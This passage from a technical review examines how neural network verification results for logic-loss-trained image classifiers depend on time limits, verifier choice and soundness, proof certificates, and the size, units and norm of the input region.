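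The 2026 study used far more computing time but kept the 30-second limit. Flinkow and colleagues report about 8 days and 19 hours of verification, eleven times as much as in the earlier comparison, and 3 days and 17 hours of training. They used the time to cover seven combinations of property and dataset, with five training runs for each network. Raising the limit tenfold could have extended verification to as much as 88 days. Choosing breadth over a longer limit is defensible, since a longer limit on a single run would not show how much the results vary between runs.

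A longer time limit may also settle few additional queries. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, ran three verifiers with a limit of 600 seconds. On one set of 500 CIFAR-10 queries, each verifier settled only 11 to 15 more queries after the first 10 seconds, so raising the limit from 10 to 600 seconds added at most 3 percentage points to the settled share. α,β-CROWN settled 193 queries in all, and its 307 timeouts took about 51.2 of the 51.7 hours it used.

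On a small MNIST network, the same tool settled 868 of 960 cases, taking 67 seconds each on average. For the average to be that high, at least 56 of them must have taken longer than 30 seconds. How many results a 30-second limit loses depends on the network and is hard to know without trying a longer limit.

Kaulen and colleagues also found a way to save computing time when limits are long. Every 10 seconds, a statistical model uses the verifier's progress to predict whether the query will finish in time. The run stops if the model predicts with at least 99% confidence that it won't. This cut running time by 64% on average and lost few cases, but the losses were uneven, with none on some networks and 10 of 979 on another. Uneven losses could favour one network over another in a comparison of training methods, so researchers would need to check for them before relying on early stopping.

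### What 30 seconds means on a given computer

The amount of work a verifier does in 30 seconds depends on the computer and the software. For the 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues built Marabou from source with support for Gurobi, a commercial program that solves linear optimisation problems, because this is faster. They write in the instructions published with their code that a standard installation also works, but that verification "will take longer and will most likely require increased timeouts". Anyone who repeats the experiment with the standard version and keeps the 30-second limit should expect a lower proved share from the same networks.

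Both comparisons of logics used the same model of processor, an Intel i9-13900KF, so their limits are roughly comparable. Limits vary much more in the wider literature. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gave α,β-CROWN five minutes on one processor core and a quarter of an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. Kaulen and colleagues gave it ten minutes on 28 cores and a whole H100. The second limit is twice as long but allows 56 times as much core time and about four times the share of the graphics processor at any moment.

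Running several queries at once shortens the whole experiment, but the queries compete for cores and memory, so one that takes 25 seconds alone may miss a 30-second limit when run alongside others. A query may also miss the limit because it outgrows the main memory and has to use the disk, which slows it down. Flinkow and colleagues set aside an extra 250 GiB of disk space for such queries in the 2026 study.

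Researchers also have to decide what the time limit covers. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, the 45-second limit applies only to branch and bound, the phase in which the verifier splits a query into smaller ones, so it excludes any earlier work. Other studies time the whole program, including startup. A limit may also apply to each image or to each query. This made no difference in the 2024 comparison, because each image needed only one query, but Flinkow and colleagues mention a stricter version of the property that would need ten. With a limit of 30 seconds per query, an image could then take five minutes, while 30 seconds per image would leave an average of 3 seconds for each query.

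### Timing rules in the verification competition

In the annual competition for neural network verifiers, whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit, and the limits in a benchmark may total at most six hours. A proposer can choose, for example, six instances with an hour each or 100 with 3.6 minutes each.

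A cap on total running time can determine the limit for each instance. One sentence-classification benchmark has 1,080 instances with a limit of 20 seconds each, for a total of exactly six hours. Its proposers chose that number of instances to meet the time constraints. The 20-second limit therefore reflects a budget shared among many instances, not an estimate of how long such proofs need.

All tools run on rented Amazon machines of equal cost, and each team picks the type that suits its tool. One type has 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor. Another has 32 cores and a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. Equal cost is a sensible standard for someone deciding which tool to pay for, but a second of running time on one machine isn't equivalent to a second on another.

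The organisers also measure each tool's start-up time by running it on tiny networks and taking the shortest time. In 2025 start-up times ranged from 0.9 to 14.2 seconds, and the organisers used them only to adjust the time limits. Without an adjustment, the slowest tool to start would lose almost half of a 30-second limit but less than 5% of a 300-second one. Since 2025 there has been no bonus for speed, so an answer just before the limit counts as much as an immediate one. Ladner and colleagues report the same timing rules for 2026, with start-up times between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds.

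Unlike the competition, which compares tools on fixed networks, a study of logic losses uses one tool to compare networks. It doesn't need equal-cost hardware, because all the networks can run on one machine. However, verifiers have many settings, and values that work well for one network can work poorly for another. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) therefore leaves α,β-CROWN at its standard configuration so that the choice of settings doesn't favor any training method, even though careful tuning is known to matter a lot. Its time limit is 1,000 seconds for its main network on two harder image datasets and 300 seconds for MNIST and some additional architectures, to keep the computation manageable. Methods tested on the same dataset and architecture get the same limit, as the comparison requires.

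Results copied from earlier papers often break this rule. A table in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) combines results from tools with a 200-second limit, one with a 600-second limit and one with an undocumented limit. The paper notes that the longer limit may have helped the 600-second tool. The mismatch puts the paper's own method at a disadvantage, because it had 200 seconds. On one MNIST network, that method proved 75.5% of the cases, and the table gives an upper bound of 76.5%, so a longer limit could add at most one percentage point.

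### Plots and statistics of running times

The most direct remedy is to record the time and outcome of every query and plot the results. The competition reports use cactus plots, which sort each tool's solved cases by running time and show how many it solves within any given time. These plots show whether two curves cross and whether a curve is still climbing at the time limit, but not whether two tools, or two networks, succeed on the same cases.

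A plot that compares networks has to separate proofs from refutations. In the 2024 comparison at ε = 0.4, the baseline would end highest on a plot of settled cases, because Marabou refuted the property for the baseline on every image without a timeout.

Wrong answers can distort the early part of a curve too. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, nearly all incorrect verdicts came within the first few seconds, while correct ones were spread much more evenly over the 900-second limit. A short limit would have kept almost all the errors and dropped many of the correct answers.

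The time axis is often logarithmic, as in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), which plots the queries that improved versions of Marabou verified. On such an axis the step from 3 to 30 seconds is as wide as the step from 30 to 300, so the extra time needed for late gains looks smaller than it is. A final count also needs a running time next to it. In the same paper, a more thorough setting verified 301 queries instead of 298, but the running time rose from 451 to 619 seconds.

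A full curve measured up to a long time limit usually also gives the result for every shorter limit. *FocusBranch* (2026) uses this to compare its method with published results from a rival tool. Those experiments allowed five hours per case, so *FocusBranch* counts any proof that took more than 1,800 seconds as a timeout. This is reasonable, but the two tools ran on different machines, and 1,800 seconds on one may correspond to 1,200 or 2,500 on the other. For the same reason, the study gives no mean running time for this comparison.

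Results for a short time limit can't be read off the record of a longer run if the verifier's schedule depends on the limit. On two of the networks that Kaulen and colleagues tested, α,β-CROWN used one technique for the first 40% of its time limit, or 240 of 600 seconds. With a limit of 100 seconds, it would have switched after 40, so the first 100 seconds of the 600-second record don't show what a 100-second run would do.

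Some researchers prefer to reduce the curve to one number. Penalised average runtime, or PAR-2, is the mean running time with each timeout counted as twice the limit:

PAR-2 = (sum of the times for settled cases + 2T · number of timeouts) / number of cases.

A lower PAR-2 score is better, and the factor of 2 is a convention (some researchers use 10). PAR-2 works reasonably well for comparing two tools on the same cases, since it rewards both speed and the number of cases settled. However, the score alone can't show whether a good result came from speed or from the number of cases settled, and scores computed with different time limits are not comparable.

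PAR-2 is a poor way to compare networks. In the invented example, with a 300-second limit, network A scores about 33 seconds and network B about 111, so A looks more than three times better even though B has 70 proofs to A's 45. A scores well mainly because the property fails on half of its images and the verifier finds each violation in a second. Applying the penalty to refuted cases as well gives 332 seconds for A and 231 for B, which puts B ahead, but it also counts 600 seconds for a case the verifier settled in one.

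Averaging times only over solved cases has the opposite weakness, since a tool that solves only easy cases looks fast. One set of averages in the cutting-planes study covers only cases that every method verified. This makes the times comparable but leaves out the cases on which the methods differ most.

Survival analysis, a branch of statistics used in medicine to study time until death or relapse, handles unfinished cases without a penalty. A query that times out at 30 seconds is called censored, because the timeout shows only that it needs more than 30 seconds. Each time a proof finishes, the standard Kaplan–Meier method calculates the fraction of open cases that remain open, and it multiplies these fractions together. If every case has the same limit and nothing else ends a run, the result is p(T) again. The method is more useful when limits differ between cases, as they do across the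 competition's benchmarks.

Proof and refutation are competing outcomes, since each rules out the other. Treating refuted cases as censored because no proof arrived overstates the share of cases proved. For network B, 80 cases are then open when the first proofs finish at 5 seconds, and 60 remain afterwards. At 100 seconds, 10 of those 60 remain. The estimated share still open is 60/80 · 10/60 = 12.5%, which suggests that the verifier proves 87.5% of the cases within 300 seconds. Treating the outcomes as competing gives the correct share, 70%. The 87.5% is an estimate of F(300), the fraction of *compliant* cases proved in time, because the calculation assumes that the refuted cases could still have been proved later.

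None of these methods shows what happens beyond the longest limit tried. Researchers could fit a formula to the curve and extend it, but individual running times are hard to predict. Kaulen and colleagues tried to forecast each query's total running time 10 seconds into the run. The forecasts were good for some networks and useless for others, and the team concluded that the results "did not generalise well enough for meaningful application". Both comparisons of logics report results at 30 seconds only, so there is little basis for estimating the share of queries proved at 300 seconds.

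## Which verifier is used and what its answers guarantee

A verifier may leave a case undecided because it runs out of time or because its method cannot prove the property however long it runs. It can also give a wrong answer. All three problems affect the published success rate, and they depend on the verifier as well as the network.

### Why a true property can stay unproved

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two identical units. Each unit computes ReLU(x), which is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The network subtracts one unit from the other and adds 0.1:

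output = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1.

The output is always 0.1, so the property "output ≥ 0" is true. The method that takes the least computation to check it is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 1 and the output between −0.9 and 1.1. These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the property. An output of −0.9 would need one unit to be 0 while the other is 1, which can't happen because both depend on the same x. Giving interval arithmetic more time would not help, because the calculation is already finished.

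Linear relaxation keeps part of this dependence by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at least x/2 and at most (x + 1)/2. The difference between the two units is then at least x/2 − (x + 1)/2 = −0.5, so the output is at least −0.4. This bound is better but still doesn't prove the property.

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If x ≤ 0, both units are 0. If x ≥ 0, both equal x, and linear relaxation can cancel them exactly. The output is 0.1 in both cases, which completes the proof.

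Interval arithmetic gains much less from splitting. On a piece of the positive range with width w, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.1 − w, so it needs ten pieces there. If the network added 0 instead of 0.1, the property would still be true, but the bound would be −w, and no finite number of pieces would be enough to prove it.

Mixed-integer solvers represent the state of each unit with a variable that must be 0 or 1. SMT solvers such as Marabou combine linear equations with case distinctions. Both can work through every on-off pattern if necessary, so they are complete for networks whose units are either on or off. Interval arithmetic and linear relaxation without splitting are incomplete.

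A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide every case only if it has unlimited time, so with a time limit it is incomplete in practice. Flinkow and colleagues describe their 2026 verification as giving "sound and complete" guarantees, which is a fair description of the algorithm, but their 30-second limit still left many cases unknown.

A failed proof must not count as a refutation in either case. No input produces the bound of −0.9, so it is not a counterexample. Counting it as one would give a network that always complies a success rate of 0%.

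The choice of tool can also bias the conditional rate. A tool that is good at attacks and weak at proofs will generally make the rate too low. Ladner and colleagues describe SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 verification competition that runs a PGD attack and then linear relaxation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Its conditional rate would be 35%, against 63% for the winner. The two tools did not cover the same benchmarks (17 for SuperSimple, 24 for α,β-CROWN), which probably explains part of the gap.

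### A navigation network that no tool could settle

*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow et al., 2024) describes an early attempt to verify a network trained with a logic loss. The network steers a small robot car along a track of Lego road plates by predicting the coordinates of the track's centre from a grey-scale camera image of 112 by 112 pixels. The team trained it once on 385 labelled images alone and once with an added fuzzy-logic loss. The property to be verified requires that a slight change to the image move the predicted point by no more than a set distance.

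During training, the logic loss drastically increased the share of predictions that satisfied the constraint. Verification was much less successful. The team found α,β-CROWN unsuitable without modification, because the network predicts coordinates instead of a class. They then tried four tools through a common interface:

- BaB and Reluplex rejected the network within 0.4 seconds because it contained unsupported operations.
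- nnenum stopped with a generic error.
- ERAN ran for about five seconds and answered "unknown".

None of these results shows whether the network complies. Reported as success rates, they would give a proved share of 0%, an interval from 0% to 100%, and a conditional rate of 0/0. The rejections came from the architecture, which includes max-pooling and tanh layers that many verifiers can't handle, so a different loss would not have changed them.

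The team also used NNV, a tool that can compute bounds on the outputs without being given a property to prove. For one example image, it gave these ranges, in pixels:

| ε | Coordinate | Ordinary training | With logic loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | x | 9–107 | 8–107 |
| 0.001 | y | 19–97 | 15–97 |
| 0.01 | x | 1–112 | 1–112 |
| 0.01 | y | 1–112 | 1–112 |

At ε = 0.01 the bounds cover the whole image for both networks, so they rule nothing out. At ε = 0.001 the bounds are slightly wider for the network trained with the logic loss.

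Bukhari and colleagues conclude that the network is sensitive to changes in its input. It may be, but loose bounds would give the same result, as they did in the ReLU example. An attack that searched for the most extreme predictions could help to tell these explanations apart. The network would be sensitive if the attack moved the predicted point by 90 pixels, while the bounds would probably be loose if a strong attack moved it by only three. A single image is too little evidence to conclude that the logic loss had no effect.

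### The same properties in different tools

*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) presents software that translates one specification into queries for several verifiers. The paper tests the software on ten properties of ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

Their results have four columns for each tool. Two give the time and answer for the original query, whose inputs are already rescaled to the range the network expects. The other two give the time and answer for the same property in the engineers' own units, with the rescaling added to the network as extra operations. All times are averages over three runs. The table below shows the original queries for five of the properties, with times in seconds. Maraboupy is the Python interface to Marabou.

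| Property | Marabou | Maraboupy | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | timeout (243) | timeout (243) | timeout (246) | proved (4) |
| 5 | proved (102) | proved (93) | timeout (246) | proved (4) |
| 6 | proved (558) | proved (566) | proved (156) | proved (7) |
| 7 | timeout (485) | timeout (484) | timeout (246) | refuted (119) |
| 10 | proved (83) | refuted (151) | proved (13) | proved (4) |

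The time limits were not uniform, with recorded timeouts ranging from 243 to 485 seconds, but the tools still differed greatly in speed. Across all ten properties, Marabou's fastest proof took 37 seconds, while nnenum settled nine properties in 7 seconds or less. With the 30-second limit used in both comparisons of logics, Marabou would have settled none of these properties and nnenum nine, so the reported results for the same networks would depend heavily on the verifier.

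nnenum is not simply the better tool. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which suits some methods much better than others. In the 2025 competition, with its wider range of networks, nnenum came sixth of seven.

The second pair of columns shows the effect of rewriting a query without changing its meaning. PyRAT proved only two of the six cases it had proved before and timed out on the other four. Marabou could not run the rewritten queries because they need an operation it doesn't support. Maraboupy reported counterexamples for properties 4, 5 and 9, although none should exist.

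Property 10 is more worrying, because Marabou and its own Python interface give different answers to the original query. Alberti and colleagues say that Marabou's proof is correct. They suspect a mismatch in numerical precision, since their specifications use double precision and the networks use single precision. A paper that uses Marabou should therefore report the version and the interface as well as the verifier's name.

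### Why logic-loss studies use Marabou

Flinkow and colleagues chose Marabou because it accepts a more general class of properties than some other solvers. They use it through Vehicle, a language for writing logical specifications, which is convenient for research on logic losses, where the properties combine "and", "or" and "not". But Vehicle connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*.

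The four properties in the 2026 study probably don't require this generality. Each one compares a network's outputs with each other or with a threshold, for one image at a time. A violation can therefore be written as a list of alternatives, each a set of inequalities that must hold together. The competition's standard format allows this, so other verifiers should in principle be able to take the same queries once someone translates them.

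According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the best tools have converged on combining linear bounds computed on a graphics processor with branch and bound. Marabou entered neither the 2025 nor the 2026 competition, so the rankings don't show whether it is behind these tools, or by how much.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compares verifiers more directly, with a limit of 100 seconds per case. On 40 cases from networks with one convolutional layer, the 2023 version of Marabou proved 3, while the 2024 version and α,β-CROWN each proved 18. With two convolutional layers, the counts were 2, 9 and 13, respectively. In both settings, the two versions of Marabou differed more from each other than the newer version did from α,β-CROWN. These networks were trained to be difficult to verify, so the results may not carry over to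 networks trained with a logic loss.

If both tools are sound, a stronger verifier can change only the cases that Marabou left undecided. Running α,β-CROWN on the 2024 comparison's 351 timeouts for DL2 and fuzzy logic at ε = 0.4 would be an easy way to find out which of the two networks actually complies more often.

Researchers can also combine tools and count a case as proved if any of them proves it. This raises the share of cases proved, but the combined result includes every tool's false proofs, so a single unsound tool makes it unsound.

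### When a proof is wrong

Soundness is easy to overlook because an unsound verifier can score very well. SobolBox, an entry in the 2025 competition, samples a network's outputs, refines the extreme values and reports a property as proved if the range it found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Under the stricter scoring rule, it had 1,122 "proofs", the third-highest number of the seven tools and more than PyRAT, which computes bounds over the whole region. A paper using such a tool could report a high proved share that was in fact another form of constraint security.

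Most verifiers aim to be sound, and their errors have two main sources: rounding and ordinary programming mistakes.

#### Rounding

Proofs usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers run networks with limited precision. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. The result depends on the order of operations, which the mathematical description of a network does not fix.

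In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that floating-point error can make a verifier's answers wrong in practice. They developed an efficient search for inputs that disprove a complete verifier's robustness claims about an already trained network. They also constructed networks that cause an incomplete verifier to give wrong results. Cordeiro and colleagues report that Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it doesn't account for numerical precision.

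Rounding inside the verifier can also produce a false proof. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives an example with two outputs, t·x and −t·x, where t is a tiny positive number. The predicted class changes when x crosses 0, so the network is not robust there. An earlier certifier calculated how fast the gap between the outputs can change and rounded the answer to 0, which would mean that no input change could alter the class. The paper's certifier, whose code is formally proved correct, computed a safe bound of about 7 × 10⁻¹² and did not certify the point.

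It is debatable whether a proof should cover the full-precision network or the deployed program. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that soundness for the full-precision network is the wrong target, since users run the deployed program. But that program can behave differently on different machines. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that parallel execution changes the order of additions and that some software chooses between algorithms at run time. A proof that covered one sequence of operations might therefore not apply on another computer.

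For ordinary networks, the practical risk from rounding errors depends mainly on the margin. These errors are usually small, so they are unlikely to matter if the correct class leads by 0.1, but they can matter if it leads by 0.0000001. DL2 stops penalizing the network as soon as the property holds, so it could leave more outputs close to the threshold than a logic that keeps rewarding a larger margin. Reporting the margins of the proved cases would show whether they are small enough for rounding errors to matter.

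#### Programming mistakes

Bugs can cause much larger errors. In the 2023 competition, Marabou appeared to verify 100% of a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network, but the result later proved unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Other tools' results had not revealed the error because none of them had found a counterexample on that benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark to catch verifiers that claim to prove false properties. They chose a point near the edge of the ball and trained the network to misclassify it but resist attacks everywhere else. They kept only the cases in which strong attacks failed, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. Constraint security on these cases would be 100%, but the property is false in every one, so any claimed proof reveals a bug in the verifier.

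Three well-known verifiers have "proved" properties that were false. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both did so on networks with average-pooling layers. They shared a software library that handled some of these layers incorrectly, so agreement between the two tools would not have been independent confirmation. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 90% of the false properties on one vision transformer, 100% on another, and 100% on a network with tanh units. The 2024 version did not "prove" any false properties, but it doesn't support vision transformers.

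None of the tested tools gave a false proof on the simpler networks, which are fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without pooling. These networks contain 137 of the 206 hidden counterexamples, but the tools rarely found them, so most of the cases ended unresolved. The lack of false proofs is therefore limited evidence that the tools are reliable, since a run that times out can't produce a false proof.

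A simpler check for researchers using logic losses is to look for images that the verifier marked as proved but on which an attack found a violation. Any such image means that either the verifier or the attack is wrong. The check takes almost no extra work if the researchers have already run the attack, but it has to be done image by image. The averages in the 2026 study pass a weaker version of it, since no proved share in the main results exceeds the corresponding constraint security.

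### Checked counterexamples and proof certificates

Anyone can confirm a refutation without trusting the verifier by running the network on the counterexample. However, the organisers of the 2025 competition found borderline counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they allowed a tolerance of 0.000001, the number of answers they counted as wrong rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT.

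A tolerance slightly changes the property being checked, so one tool may correctly prove the original property while another correctly refutes the relaxed version. In 2026 the organisers therefore required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated region. A counterexample whose output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

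The competition's 2026 error table counts wrong answers and missing counterexamples together, so the 955 entries for Agate, a new tool, do not mean that it produced 955 false proofs. Its developer attributes the poor performance partly to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

Proofs are harder to check, since there is no single input to try. A proof certificate records the steps so that a much simpler program can check them. In the ReLU example, call the two units a and b. The certificate would first record the split into x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0. In the second case, a and b both equal x, so a violation, which requires a − b + 0.1 < 0, would mean 0.1 < 0, which is impossible. In the first case, both units are 0, which gives the same contradiction. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole region and that the arithmetic in each one leads to a contradiction. It doesn't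 have to find the split, which is usually the step that takes the most computation.

Marabou can produce certificates of this kind for several types of unit, which is an advantage for logic-loss studies that already use it. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could still make rounding errors. Another checker, written in the Imandra language, uses exact arithmetic but is slower. The competition organisers describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

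Researchers could check a random sample of the proof certificates instead of all of them. If an exact checker accepted all 60 certificates in a sample, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the study's certificates were faulty. Even a valid certificate covers only the network and the property as they were given to the verifier. It doesn't rule out a mistake in translating the original specification, or a difference between the verified network and the program that runs.

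## The size and scale of the input region

A proof covers only the input region stated in the query. When that region is an ε-ball, the researchers choose its size, and this choice can affect the success rate more than the training method does.

A network that satisfies the constraint throughout a large ball also satisfies it in every smaller ball around the same image, so increasing ε cannot raise the true satisfaction rate.

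The toy network's output, 9 + 20d, must not exceed 10, and it stays within this limit for every ε up to 0.05. After retraining, the output is 9 + 8d and stays within the limit for every ε up to 0.125. A study that used ε = 0.04 would report that both versions pass and would show no benefit from retraining. The benefit would appear at ε = 0.1, where only the retrained version passes, but not at ε = 0.15, where both fail.

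With many images, each image x has its own largest ε at which the property holds, its radius r(x). The satisfaction rate is then a curve:

s(ε) = share of images with r(x) ≥ ε.

The gap between two networks on this curve is often widest at intermediate region sizes. It is usually small at first, because both networks comply on most of the original images, and small again once the region is so large that both fail on almost all of them. The results for classification robustness on MNIST in the 2026 study by Flinkow and colleagues follow this pattern. At ε = 0 the property only requires a correct prediction, so the satisfaction rate is the ordinary accuracy: 97.6% for the baseline and 96.1% for quantitative linear logic (QLL). At ε = 0.1, Marabou proved the property for 0.0% of images with the baseline and 88.2% with QLL. At ε = 0.2, it proved 0.0% and 46.0%. QLL's lead therefore goes from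 −1.5 points to 88.2 and then to 46.0, although the networks are the same throughout.

The curves can also cross. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks at several values of ε. At 1/255, the attack succeeded on 38% of images against a network with adversarial training (training on attacked images) and 43% against one trained with a robust loss. The order was reversed at larger values, with respective rates of 68% and 57% at 4/255, and 92% and 73% at 8/255. Of 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported only one ε.

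### Results at the training ε and at half of it

In the 2026 study, Flinkow and colleagues verified each network at the ε used in training and at half that value. The table gives the percentage proved for four combinations of property and dataset, with the differences in percentage points.

| Property and dataset | ε | Baseline | DL2 | QLL | DL2 minus baseline | QLL minus DL2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
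| Clothing/footwear, Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 54.0 | 85.6 | 99.6 | 31.6 | 14.0 |
| Clothing/footwear, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 19.0 | 31.0 | 97.4 | 12.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong classification robustness, MNIST | 0.05 | 66.6 | 95.6 | 100.0 | 29.0 | 4.4 |
| Strong classification robustness, MNIST | 0.1 | 2.0 | 24.2 | 93.4 | 22.2 | 69.2 |
| Strong classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 41.0 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 44.0 | 15.0 |
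| Strong classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 99.0 | 15.2 | 83.8 |
| Classification robustness, MNIST | 0.1 | 0.0 | 38.6 | 88.2 | 38.6 | 49.6 |
| Classification robustness, MNIST | 0.2 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 46.0 | 10.4 | 35.6 |

The clothing/footwear rows use QLL with p = 1, where p sets how closely the logic's smooth "and" follows an exact maximum. The other rows use p = 5. For clothing/footwear at ε = 0.1, p = 5 gave 87.2%.

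If a paper reported clothing/footwear only at ε = 0.05, readers would conclude that DL2 brings most of the improvement and QLL adds a little. When the same networks are tested at ε = 0.1, DL2 appears to help only slightly and QLL to bring most of the improvement. On MNIST, DL2 and QLL both score near 100% on strong classification robustness at ε = 0.05, but their scores differ by 69.2 points at ε = 0.1.

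The fall in DL2's gain over the baseline, from 31.6 points at ε = 0.05 to 12.0 at ε = 0.1, may mean only that proofs for DL2 took too long. At ε = 0.1, Marabou left 36.6% of the clothing/footwear cases unknown for DL2 and 1.8% for the baseline, so the true gain could be from 10.2 to 48.6 points. That overlaps with the possible range at 0.05, which is 19.2 to 40.4. QLL's lead over DL2 did grow, since it was between 5.2 and 14.2 points at 0.05 and between 29.8 and 68.4 at 0.1, and these ranges don't overlap.

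Results at two values of ε also bound the true rates between them. Averaged over the five runs, QLL's true rate is at least 97.4% for every ε up to 0.1, and DL2's is at most 94.4% for every ε from 0.05 upwards. QLL's average is therefore higher throughout the range from 0.05 to 0.1, although nobody ran the verifier between those two values.

The baseline's result was 19.0% in all five runs. Images of trousers and bags, two of the ten classes, satisfy the property automatically, so 19 of them in a fixed sample of 100 would produce this figure. If that is the explanation, the result cannot fall below 19% at any ε, and at ε = 0.1 Marabou did not prove the property for any other image with the baseline network.

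On the dice, whether fuzzy logic beats the baseline for the exactly-one property depends on the choice of ε. All four fuzzy logics score higher than the baseline at half the training ε (28.9% to 31.9%, against 27.6%) but lower at the full value (2.9% to 5.9%, against 6.2%). These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the safest reading is that fuzzy logic made no clear difference. A paper that tested only one of the two values could easily have reported a small benefit or a small harm.

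### What "ε = 0.1" means

#### Units

Readers can interpret ε only if they know the scale of the inputs. Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. Many then standardise the values by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For MNIST these are about 0.131 and 0.308 on the 0-to-1 scale.

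Subtracting the mean shifts the image and the ball together, so only the division matters:

ε on the standardised scale = ε on the 0-to-1 scale / 0.308.

An ε of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 0.325 after standardisation, and an ε of 0.1 on standardised inputs is only 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. The first allows the original brightness levels to change by about 25 and the second by about 8. In the 2026 results for clothing/footwear, doubling ε cut DL2's proved share from 85.6% to 31.0%, so an unstated 3.2-fold difference in ε could easily outweigh the effect of the training method.

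Software varies in the scale it uses for ε. VeriVITAL's *Image Classification*, a documentation page for the verifier NNV, sets ε = 1 for traffic signs on the 0-to-255 scale, which is about 0.004 on the 0-to-1 scale. PyPI's *Property-Driven Machine Learning* describes a training framework written by the first author of the QLL study. Its ε-ball takes the mean and standard deviation as inputs along with ε, presumably to convert between scales. If the colour channels of an image have different standard deviations, standardisation turns the cube into a box with unequal sides.

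#### Norms

The norm is the rule for measuring distance. The ε-ball used so far limits the largest change in any coordinate, which is the ℓ∞ norm of the change. The Euclidean or ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image change by 0.1, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1 but the Euclidean distance is 0.1 · √784 = 2.8. A Euclidean ball of radius 0.1 allows a uniform change of less than 0.004 per pixel, so proving robustness in it is a much weaker result than proving robustness in the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius.

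Verification studies mostly use ℓ∞ because it gives each pixel its own lower and upper bound, and both are linear. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for the Vehicle specification language, warns that other distances may not be feasible with Marabou, which works with linear arithmetic. These practical advantages don't make ℓ∞ a good model of the changes that users will meet. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white, which puts the image far outside a ball of radius 0.1, even though a person would hardly notice the shift.

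Robustness rankings may not carry over from one norm to another. Risse and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks at distances typical for each norm and found that one was more robust at an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255, and the other at a Euclidean distance of 0.1.

#### Clipping

Subtracting 0.1 from a black pixel gives a negative brightness, which is not a valid pixel value. Clipping removes images with such pixels from the ball. Most of an MNIST image is black background, and for these pixels clipping halves the range from [−0.1, 0.1] to [0, 0.1].

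Vehicle's tutorial requires every pixel of a perturbed image to be between 0 and 1, and VeriVITAL's example clips the bounds at 0 and 255. In their 2026 study, Flinkow and colleagues define the ball over all real-valued inputs and mention no clipping. A proof for the unclipped ball also covers the clipped one, but a counterexample may be an invalid image, and the network may still satisfy the property on every valid image in the ball. The satisfaction rate without clipping is therefore no higher than the rate with it.

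Clipping can also distort the comparison between attacks and proofs. The example code in the PyPI description passes the smallest and largest input values to the attack, presumably to keep its pixels within that range. If a study clips the attack but not the verifier's region, part of the gap between constraint security and the share of inputs proved arises because the attack and the proof cover different regions. If the inputs are standardised, the limits also need converting, to about −0.42 for black and 2.82 for white.

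### When no network can satisfy the property

On the 0-to-1 scale, a grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible image. At ε = 0.5, the ball around each picture of a 3 and the ball around each picture of a 7 both contain this image. Classification robustness requires the network to give 3 the highest score there for the first picture and 7 for the second. No network can do both. (The QLL study's version allows ties, so it could hold for both pictures if the two scores were exactly equal.)

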